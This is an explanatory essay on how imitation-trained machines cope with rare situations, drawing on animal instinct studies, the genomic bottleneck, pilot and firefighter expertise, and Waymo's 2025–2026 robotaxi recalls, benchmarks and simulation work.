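An essay in Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory of how built-in goals work. He divides the brain into a part that learns throughout life, including the cortex, and a mostly hardwired part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose signals train the learning part. The learning part has much the same structure in squirrels and people. On this theory, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another largely because their hardwired parts reward different things. The essay cites some supporting evidence, such as the disproportionately large number of cell types in the hardwired regions of the mouse brain, but says the theory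 is far from validated in detail.

Songbirds are a better-understood case. They learn their songs by imitation, but the urge to imitate is an instinct. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times, and certain neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the remembered one or further from it.

These forms of instinct show up differently in recordings. A fixed response appears whenever something triggers it, so a car trained on enough recordings of startled drivers could learn to swerve. Goals are harder to recover because, as with Ann and Ben, different goals often lead to the same actions. A learning bias may have had most of its effect before the recording begins. A machine trained on adult birdsong could reproduce the song, but it would keep singing that song even if placed beside a bird with a different one.

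### Monkeys that learned fear from a screen

People commonly fear snakes, spiders and heights. They fear hammers, guns and electrical outlets much less often, though these may be at least as likely to hurt them. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution had prepared people to acquire some fears quickly. His proposal is hard to test on adults because they have all heard about snakes.

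The laboratory-raised monkeys in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) had no experience of snakes or flowers, and before their training they readily reached over a toy snake to get food. However, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) lists fear of snakes among the abilities a monkey has soon after birth.

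To show exactly the same fear directed at different objects, the researchers filmed two monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film to replace those snakes with either another toy snake or artificial flowers. In the first experiment, 22 monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each monkey saw 144 one-minute scenes of fear.

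Before and after the sessions, an experimenter placed a treat behind the real toy or flowers and timed how long the monkey took to reach over for it. Observers also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. The monkeys that had watched the snake version became slower to reach over a toy snake and more distressed by it. Those that had watched the flower version still reached over flowers about as quickly as over wooden blocks.

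A second experiment used 20 monkeys, a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every tape included both toys, with a frightened monkey facing one and a calm monkey facing the other. Monkeys that saw another monkey frightened of the crocodile came to fear it. Those that saw one frightened of the rabbit came to fear neither toy, and became a little calmer around the rabbit. Both groups saw a crocodile and a frightened monkey on the same tape, so the monkey had to appear frightened of the crocodile itself for others to learn the fear.

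Cook and Mineka also describe an earlier experiment in which 13 monkeys watched other monkeys act afraid of flowers and calm around snakes. Few of the 13 showed any sign of fearing flowers afterwards, and two seemed to have become afraid of snakes instead. Monkeys learned about as fast when flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did, so the flowers were not simply hard to notice or remember.

The snake and flower tapes showed the same fearful behaviour, but the monkeys that watched them learned to fear only snakes. Nothing in the tapes would have led a network trained on them from scratch to copy one fear and not the other. The difference came from the watching monkeys, so further study of the tapes could not have revealed it.

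The bias does not make fear inevitable. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which Mineka and Cook first let monkeys watch a calm companion with snakes. When those monkeys later watched a frightened monkey with snakes, they learned less fear or none.

Cook and Mineka admit that they had little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, and they could not tell which features of the toys mattered. The result may not fully apply to people either. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) reviewed studies of monkeys and people and proposed an evolved fear system that responds automatically and is hard to control by thinking. But in *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013) showed children aged six to eleven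 pictures of flowers, caterpillars, snakes, worms and Australian marsupials, some of them alongside scared faces. The faces increased the children's fear by similar amounts for most of the pictures. The researchers suggest that children bypass the bias when they learn about threats from adults. If so, children copy more freely than monkeys do and are more like a cloned policy in this respect.

### How a bias reduces the examples needed

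Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a simple way to think about a learning bias. Let D mean that an object is dangerous and e that a companion is afraid of it. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid e)}{P(\text{not }D\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid D)}{P(e\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose companions are 20 times as likely to show fear of a dangerous object as of a harmless one. If a monkey starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a snake is dangerous, one frightened companion raises them to 5 to 1. If it starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that a flower is dangerous, the odds are still only 1 to 500 after one frightened companion, and they reach 16 to 1 after four independent ones. The real monkeys saw 144 scenes, but the same two performers appeared in all of them, so the scenes were far from independent.

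An archive covering thousands of wild monkeys could make the bias toward learning to fear snakes rather than flowers unnecessary, because it would show many monkeys avoiding snakes and few avoiding flowers. The bias reduces the number of examples needed, so it matters most when examples are scarce, as they are in unusual situations. But it would also make a monkey slow to learn that a flower is poisonous.

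A bias that evolved for snakes won't help a driver stuck behind an empty robotaxi, but broader biases might help her read an officer's gaze. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants could learn this skill. In the model, the infant has built-in sensitivities to faces and to one thing moving another. The second lets it pick out hands. It can then learn to tell where someone is looking by assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands. If people do learn this way, the driver's skill began with a few simple biases and grew through years of looking at faces. A network can learn to recognise gaze without those biases, but somebody has to supply it with labelled pictures.

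### The hawk and the goose

Researchers can mistake something an animal learned for an instinct. In the 1930s the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen moved a bird-shaped silhouette over young birds. It looked like a hawk when it moved short end first and like a goose when it moved long end first. Only the hawk shape alarmed the birds, which seemed to show that they could recognise a hawk from birth.

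In 1955 Hirsch and other researchers failed to reproduce the result in chickens. In 1961 Wolfgang Schleidt tested free-ranging geese, ducks and turkeys. The birds feared the silhouettes whatever their shape, and the fear faded with repetition. He also tested five turkeys raised indoors without windows, and those results also fitted habituation, the gradual loss of a response to something that keeps happening. On this explanation, birds living outdoors get used to geese, which they see often, but stay afraid of hawks, which they seldom see. Other researchers found a stronger fear of hawk shapes in some birds, depending on the species and its experience. Schleidt returned to the subject fifty years later in *The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011).

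If habituation explains the result, the birds inherit alarm at things overhead and a way of getting used to them, which is simpler than inheriting a picture of a hawk. An engineer could easily program this, but a clone might not acquire it from recordings. A clone trained where geese are common could learn to flee from hawks and ignore geese. In a new place where harmless long-tailed birds flew over all day, it would keep fleeing from them, while a real bird would soon stop.

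### Old skills and a small genome

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had far longer to refine perception and movement than deliberate reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in a passage that Zador quotes. People also find the older skills hardest to describe, which makes them the hardest to program. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox reflects what AI researchers have chosen to work on and does not predict which problems will be hard.

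The paradox is less of an obstacle to imitation than to programming. Zador wrote in 2019 that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher. Since then, robots have learned to fold laundry and make espresso by the methods described earlier.

Zador also asked how much evolution could have built in. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth two bits:

$$3\times10^{9}\times2 = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 0.75\ \text{gigabytes}$$

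The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, called synapses. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need

$$10^{14}\times37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador rounds the gap up to at least six orders of magnitude, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats the figure. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate five to six orders of magnitude, using slightly different numbers for the cortex alone. Zador calls the limit the "genomic bottleneck".

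The genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size. Evolution can also copy a useful module and put it to a new use, as *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) explains. The genome of a small worm with 302 neurons, however, has ample room to specify each connection.

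A person's genome is under a gigabyte, and part of that is for building the body outside the brain, so it has little room for a separate response to every unusual situation. Most of what people inherit for such situations is probably more general, in the form of goals and learning biases, which recordings reveal least. But the same limit means there can't be very much of it, so if engineers knew which goals and biases mattered, they might be able to build them in.

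Engineers would still have to find what evolution found, by Zador's estimate, with quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. He suggests that "supervised learning" could just as well be called "supervised evolution", because training a network has to accomplish what evolution and a lifetime's learning do together. Comparing the millions of examples a network needs with the few a child needs is therefore misleading, because the child starts with what evolution found.

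### A genome for an artificial network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could give a network useful abilities before it learned anything. They trained a network with about 636,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to the result, and used the small one to generate a new large network.

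A small network, or "genome", with 1,973 parameters could generate a large one that recognised 94 per cent of digits before any further training, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for guessing. With a genome of 613 parameters, the figure was 79 per cent. For colour photographs of subjects such as cats and aeroplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than the large network gave 76 per cent before further training, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

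The head start did not make the photograph network learn faster afterwards. When the researchers gave the digit network pictures of clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch. But a network learned to read house numbers faster when it inherited only the lowest layers of the photograph network, which respond to simple visual features. A network that inherited the first layer through the genome reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied that layer directly.

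The researchers also trained a simulated cheetah to run by trial and error. Without a genome, it often moved forward in odd ways, such as sliding on its chin, but with one it ran normally. When they increased gravity by half, both versions did badly at first, but the one with the genome recovered much sooner. The genome was too small to preserve every trick the trained network had learned, and it lost the ones that failed in stronger gravity.

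This is some evidence that a compact inheritance can help with a change nobody prepared for, although the clothes experiment gave the opposite result. The genomes also held only starting connections. The researchers suggest that later work could let the learning rules evolve too, which would be closer to the bias in Cook and Mineka's monkeys.

### Fire commanders and the limits of intuition

Instinct may give people a start, but they need experience to deal with a burning house. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about their most difficult incidents. The commanders usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare at least two. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he looked for another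 plan only if changing the first one didn't work.

Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. He expected the fire to die down when they sprayed it, but it did not. The living room was too hot for such a small fire, and the fire was too quiet. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

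The firefighter had never seen a fire like this, but he knew ordinary kitchen fires well enough to notice that this one was different. Like Dreyfus's expert driver, he acted before he could explain why. To copy him, a machine would need records of the heat and the sound, and it would have to learn to leave when a fire did not match its predictions, even without knowing the cause. Records of thousands of ordinary kitchen fires could help it learn this, although none of them shows the right action.

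Klein had a high opinion of expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experts can feel confident even when these conditions don't hold. One of their examples is a physician known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, who was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

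Drivers get excellent feedback on steering because the car responds at once, but very little on how to deal with an officer's ambiguous wave, which they may see only a few times in their lives. A large archive of driving may provide enough practice where one driver's experience does not, but it provides feedback only if it shows which drivers guessed right. Kahneman and Klein accept that where the cues are weak, simple formulas often beat experts, partly because a formula gives the same answer every time.

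### Practised emergencies and surprises

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies that most of them will never face in the air. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies in a simulator, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

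The researchers think that pilots in training get a lot of practice at responding to an emergency but little at recognising one, because they know what is coming. Recordings of those sessions would have the same gap, so a clone could learn an excellent stall recovery from them without learning to notice a stall. Recordings of surprised pilots might show more of the skill of recognising an emergency, as with Zisselman and colleagues' blindfolded experts, but they would also include more mistakes.

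### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. Less than four minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Sullenberger flew while his first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, worked through the checklist for a double engine failure. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, the checklist was written for a failure at high altitude, with time to restart an engine, and the crew got through only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. This kept the plane's electrical power and automatic stall protection working, and investigators considered it important to the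 outcome.

Sullenberger also had to judge whether he could reach a runway. The investigators later had pilots try this in a simulator. Those who turned back immediately reached a runway in about half their attempts, but they knew in advance what would happen. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the situation, and crashed. These results support Sullenberger's choice of the river, although he could not have calculated this at the time.

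The failure was a new combination of familiar problems. The pilots knew about bird strikes, gliding and engine restarts, but no one had trained them for losing both engines this low over a city. All three sources in the table contributed. The crew presumably wanted to live, the checklist gave Skiles a sequence to follow, and Sullenberger had decades of experience in judging height and distance. But the crew flew the final approach too slowly, which contributed to a hard landing, and they never reached the checklist item for closing the openings below the waterline.

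### The ceiling that human performance sets

A perfect imitator would handle surprises as well as people do, which may be no better than Casner's pilots did. Whether a clone can do better than the people it copies depends on how engineers use the recordings. Suppose that 60 per cent of pilots respond correctly to an unexpected stall and 10 per cent make each of four different mistakes. A clone that chooses each action as often as the pilots did will be right 60 per cent of the time. A clone that always takes the most common action will be right every time, provided it recognises the stall. Always taking the most common action removes the less common mistakes, as the clean-up effect did in the flight-simulator autopilots.

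A policy that copies the most common response cannot remove mistakes that most people make. If 60 per cent of pilots pull the nose up when they should lower it, the policy will pull it up every time. Averaging the responses can be worse. If half the drivers in a log swerve left around a mattress and half swerve right, a policy that takes the average steering angle will hit it. Engineers can instead train on only the better responses, but then somebody has to judge which ones those were.

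A machine also has advantages that do not come from the demonstrators. It doesn't get tired or distracted, and a car with eight cameras can monitor the road ahead and behind at the same time. Even an ordinary human response may work better if it comes half a second sooner. In rare but recorded situations, a machine can also draw on a large archive, as the customer-support assistant did.

People, too, are least reliable in new kinds of situations, so the standard for a first encounter is lower than stories like Flight 1549 suggest. Most drivers who come up behind an empty robotaxi for the first time probably hesitate, and some do something foolish. A machine that slowed down and waited might do about as well. The standard rises over the following weeks because the drivers learn from what happens. Sutton and Byrnes doubt that an imitator can learn this way.

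## How driverless cars have fared in unusual traffic situations

By August 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. They have encountered flooded roads, roadworks and police officers directing traffic. When these situations reveal a safety defect, Waymo must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Driving is therefore the longest public test of how machines that learn from human behaviour cope with unusual situations. But Waymo also uses reinforcement learning, simulation and separate safety checks, so its failures can't be attributed to imitation alone.

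### How Waymo trains its cars

Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three programs built from one large model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates artificial traffic for it to drive in, and the Critic grades the driving.

The large model has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained with Google's Gemini. It is meant for scenes where the car needs to know more than the shape of the road. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, the slow part can prompt the car to turn round even if the next lane is clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gives another example, a police officer using hand signals at a collision. The slow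 part only supplies hints because it reacts too slowly to control the car and is poor at judging space.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so engineers use imitation learning again to train a smaller network, with the full model as the demonstrator. They also train the Driver in the Simulator, using rewards and penalties. The company uses the Critic to find poor driving on real roads, then generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. As in DAgger, the corrections cover situations that the policy's own actions led to.

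A separate program checks every path the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo used to rely heavily on records of human driving, but by December 2025 it had far more miles from its own driverless cars. Much of the Driver's training data is therefore now its own past behaviour, with corrections.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), the company's researchers reported that adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut safety failures by 38 per cent in the hardest scenarios. This supports the view that driving systems need practice to learn what demonstrations leave out, though most of the failures in those scenarios evidently remained.

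A car trained only by imitation could do at least as well as Waymo's in some unusual situations, because a feature that engineers add for one purpose can cause a failure elsewhere.

### Tests on recorded rare scenes

Outside researchers can't examine Waymo's Driver, but they can test their own models on its recordings. Xu and colleagues at Waymo collected 4,021 segments of rare scenes from the company's logs, about 12 hours in total. A model must propose the car's path for the next five seconds.

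The obvious way to score a path is to measure its distance from the one the recorded car took. But a driver can often deal with a falling scooter in several good ways, and the recorded car took only one of them. Xu and colleagues therefore had trained raters choose three possible paths for each scene and mark them from 0 to 10. Raters took off two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or slow progress. A model's path earns

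$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}$$

where s is the raters' mark for a nearby path and d is the distance from that path, as a multiple of the distance allowed. At speeds above about 40 kilometres an hour, the allowed sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. If a model's path is 1.2 metres to the side of a path marked 10, it earns 6.3 for the three-second point and the full 10 for the five-second point, an average of about 8.2. No path gets less than 4.

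In the 2025 results, where scores could range from 4 to 10, a small network using only the three front cameras scored 7.54. The best score that Xu and colleagues discuss was 7.99, from Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning before it proposes a path. The two scores were closer to each other than to a perfect 10.

Raters gave low marks to some models that came very close to the recorded paths and high marks to some that strayed further from them. Closeness to the demonstrator's path therefore did not reliably indicate good driving in rare scenes. Poutine was also trained with reinforcement learning, using the raters' score as its reward. A similar model, rewarded for closeness to the recorded path, gained less from reinforcement learning and scored 7.56. The two models also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

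In one of the researchers' own tests, training a model on extra rare scenes from the collection raised its score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. All of these tests use recordings, so a model never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

### Models that don't do what they say

Many recent driving models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers hope this will help the models apply general knowledge to situations they have rarely seen. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten such models act on their written reasoning. They collected 1,000 uncommon scenes over two years, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. A program compared the steering and speed changes in each model's written reasoning with those in its proposed path.

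The models' written reasoning did not match the driving they proposed in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the model. For example, a model might output text saying that the right side of its lane was closed, so it would slow down and steer slightly left, and then a plan to continue straight at the same speed.

When a model's written plan disagreed with the path it produced, the plan was usually better. Converting the written plans into paths with a simple model of how a car moves improved the average results of eight of the ten models. These eight were better at describing what to do than at producing a path, like someone who has memorized Polanyi's driving manual but can't yet drive.

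The exceptions were two versions of Alpamayo, a model made for driving, which drove best in the test. Their paths were better than their written plans, as one would expect of a skilled person who can't fully explain what she does. Hiding the reasoning from the part of the model that chose the path had almost no effect on their driving.

None of the ten models drove well. On a scale where 10 means driving like the expert and 4 means taking a safe path that ignores the route instruction, the best average score was 5.06. Wagner and colleagues conclude that models that reason generalise better to rare scenes than models that don't. Three of the four driving models that reason scored higher than all three that don't, but the fourth scored lower than two of those three.

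Waymo's design also depends on a language model's advice changing what the car does, but neither of the company's posts gives figures on how often this happens.

### Five recalls

To recall its robotaxis, a company notifies the regulator of a defect, then updates the software or restricts where the cars can go, usually without taking them to a garage. Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 included these five.

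| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---:|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on too early | Software update |
| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | Kept away from roads at risk, while engineers worked on a fix |
| Freeway construction zones, summer 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones and drove at speed | Software update |
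| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and carried on | Kept off freeways, while engineers worked on a fix |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped as an officer had directed | Software update |

The filings for the first three explain what the cars did, but not how Waymo had trained the part of the system responsible.

### Floodwater and traffic cones

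On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* reported that this happened in San Antonio.

A human driver can't see how deep the water is either, but she might look for the kerb, wait to see whether another car gets through, or remember that the road dips under the bridge. She also doesn't want to be trapped in a sinking car, and she can turn round if she isn't sure. People do drive into floods, though, and the filing doesn't compare human drivers with driverless cars.

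Flooding is rare but recorded. Xu and colleagues' list of scenes to look for in Waymo's logs, published the year before, includes flooded roads. The car also detected the water, so it failed because it gave the flood too little weight, not because it had never seen one.

Waymo first responded by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This did not make the cars any better at judging water. The approach is close to Autor's idea of arranging the surroundings so that the machine needs less skill.

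Two sets of incidents led to the construction-zone recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp. A human driver could have avoided this by reading the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

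A car can fit through the gaps in a row of cones, but drivers treat the row as a wall because they know it marks a closed lane. That knowledge is part of the collective knowledge Collins describes. A driver who had to swerve through the cones to avoid a crash would brake hard once she saw workers. Closed lanes are rare, but they appear in recordings of driving. A closed lane next to some other danger may be a new combination, and driverless cars then had to determine which of the two mattered more.

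The fleet also made the same mistake seven times in one day. Cars that share a policy are likely to share its faults. Seven people approaching the same roadworks would have different habits, and most of them would probably stay out.

Driverless cars can also share improvements faster than any group of human drivers could learn the same lesson. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had the new version by 29 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car down if it might be in one.

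But the lesson seems to have been too narrow. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

### When one good habit overrides another

Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. By the time of the first filing, the company knew of 12 citations for this, and there had been no collisions. American drivers often see stopped school buses with flashing red lights, the rule is in every handbook, and a large archive of driving must contain many examples.

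NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that engineers had designed the cars not to get in the way of buses. This caused no trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way.

More demonstrations of people stopping for school buses might not have prevented this fault, because the car could already stop for them. The fault came from combining two sensible behaviours, and appeared only when a third part of the system changed. Human drivers also know that they shouldn't block a bus, but they seldom have to be told that this doesn't apply while children are crossing.

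Waymo's November 2025 update was meant to keep the system from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

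The cars detected the flood, the school buses and perhaps some of the cones, but gave them too little weight. Dreyfus thought that people see what matters because of their needs and concerns. The recalls fit his account, though a handful of incidents isn't enough to tell whether better training would have the same effect as those needs and concerns.

### An officer the car could no longer see

The November recall over manual traffic control followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes. Officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Passing cars then briefly hid the officer, the way ahead looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

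A human driver would probably have stayed where she was. She knows that the officer is still standing behind the passing cars, and that an instruction to stop lasts until the officer cancels it. People learn the first so early in childhood that nobody thinks of it as part of driving. The second is a convention that few driving instructors would think to mention.

A car could easily fail to learn the second from recordings. In most recordings of an officer stopping a car, the officer probably stays in view until she waves the car on, so "wait while you can see the signal" and "wait until the officer releases you" lead to the same actions, just as Ann's rule and Ben's did while the traffic lights were working. The rules lead to different actions only in recordings where a lorry hides the officer for a few seconds. It isn't publicly known whether Waymo's car learned the wrong rule this way or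 failed for another reason.

People rarely direct traffic by hand, but there are recordings of it. Xu and colleagues also looked for scenes with uniformed people directing traffic. An officer hidden from the car at the wrong moment is better described as a new combination of familiar parts, since the car could follow a hand signal and drive through an intersection with an obstructed view.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September, four months after the crash. So its cars had not yet received the correction in August, when a company post used an officer's hand signals to illustrate the value of its language model. The Straits Times reports that the update was complete on 6 November.

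### A ban from the freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department was mainly concerned about active construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions three such incidents in Burlingame. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States.

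A day after three cars entered a construction zone, one of the company's cars tried to pass a police traffic break, which added to the pressure. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around. Traffic breaks are rare but recorded, and even a driver who has never seen one can work out that the police want everyone to stay behind them. She does this using some knowledge of what police do and want, which she could have picked up without ever driving on a freeway.

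Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything if it had got past, because Waymos are good at avoiding obstacles. He thinks the danger is that police and road workers may treat the road beyond a traffic break as closed. If they have stopped looking out for cars, a car can be dangerous even when it keeps a safe distance from everything in view.

Hogan expects engineers to solve such problems one at a time as they come up, and points out that people learned to handle them the same way. But a driver who makes a mistake at an intersection can adjust within seconds and will probably remember it the next day. Waymo took months to correct the hand-signal fault, though it then did so in the whole fleet. The company's way may work better for situations that many cars will meet again, but it doesn't help the first car that meets them.

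### Crash rates against human drivers

Despite its recalls, Waymo reports much lower crash rates than human drivers. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, the company claimed a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. Rivers cites a later claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, or a twentyfold reduction. The Los Angeles Times, using Waymo's data from 170 million miles, reports that the cars are 13 times safer than human drivers when measured by crashes involving pedestrians.

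All of these figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them. The comparison also depends on which human drivers, roads and types of crash the company chooses. But the difference is tenfold, so even if Waymo's true rate of serious crashes were twice what it calculates, it would still be a fifth of the rate for human drivers.

Crash rates are a very poor measure of how driverless cars handle unusual situations. Waymo provided more than half a million trips a week in May 2026. At that rate it would have made about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, and it reported 11 incidents in closed lanes over the same period. That is about one in 260,000 trips, although the rate per freeway trip must be higher. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury, so they don't count towards the crash rate.

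Waymo also keeps its cars away from conditions they handle badly. The cars avoided faster roads at risk of flooding after April, and freeways after November. This is sensible, but the crash rate therefore describes only the driving Waymo allows, while some people have to drive to work in a storm.

A driverless car can therefore be safer than human drivers on average and still handle a traffic break worse than nearly all of them. Its constant attention helps in ordinary traffic, where most crashes happen. Average safety matters more to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, but the recalls are better evidence of whether the car has acquired the human skill of coping with the unexpected.

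### Making rare scenes to order

Engineers can try to make up for a shortage of recordings of rare events, such as floods, by simulating them. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes with camera images and lidar readings. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can show things Waymo's cars have never recorded. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or turn a dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

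The simulated cars react to the Driver. In a replay of a recorded drive, other cars move as they did originally, even if the Driver swerves at them. This makes a replay almost useless for practice, because it doesn't show what the Driver's own actions would lead to.

The February examples included a flooded residential street with furniture floating in the water. Two months later, a Waymo drove into a real flood. The company hasn't said whether it had trained its cars on simulated floods by then. For such training to work, the simulated car would have to lose control when the water was deep enough, however realistic the water looked. Otherwise, the car might learn to drive through.

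Training on synthetic scenes has had encouraging results for hazards that engineers have already identified. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) added 500 artificial clips of trucks carrying trees to the 50,000 real clips used to train a detection program. The share of these trucks it found rose from 1.0 to 69.7 per cent, and it remained just as good at finding ordinary objects. A small number of targeted examples can therefore greatly improve recognition of a rare object. The study doesn't test whether the car then responds properly, which the flood recall suggests can be harder.

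Dashcams record many strange events, but only from the front, while driving policies usually need several views. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, used a video generator to fill in the missing views, then trained a policy called Alpamayo R1 on the results. They tested it in a simulator on 53 rare events, where its actions changed what happened next. Its average score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, and its collision rate fell from 58.8 per cent to zero. Real recordings from several cameras gave a score of 0.764, so the generated views were nearly as useful.

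Most of the improvement may have come from extra driving data of any sort. After training on 10,000 randomly chosen clips, the policy already scored 0.716 and collided in 11.1 per cent of events. Judging by the collision rates, the test appears to have had about 18 events, so 11.1 per cent would be only two collisions. Rare scenes seem to have helped, but the test is too small to show by how much.

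Adding more rare scenes did not always help. When Liu and colleagues added artificial views based on Waymo's collection, the policy handled cyclists, roadworks and uncommon vehicles better but complex intersections worse. They attribute the decline to the collection having too few scenes in which people or cones direct traffic. The benefit depended on whether the added scenes resembled those in the test, which nobody can ensure for hazards they haven't foreseen.

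### Hazards nobody thought of

A simulator can produce a hazard that no engineer has imagined, as long as it contains the parts. Suppose an accident requires five circumstances, such as an officer, a passing lorry and a car hidden behind a skip, and each appears independently in one simulated mile out of ten. All five will occur together about once in 100,000 miles. Waymo's cars have driven tens of billions of simulated miles, so the combination would have come up by chance at least 100,000 times. It seems a simulator could have produced the crash of 8 May in this way.

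If any one of the five never appears in the simulator, the accident won't happen there, however long it runs. A model trained on videos from all over the world can draw on many more parts than one city's driving logs contain, which is an advantage over imitation from recordings alone. But it still has to simulate people's behaviour accurately. For example, a simulated traffic break is of little use if the simulated police don't try to stop a car that overtakes them.

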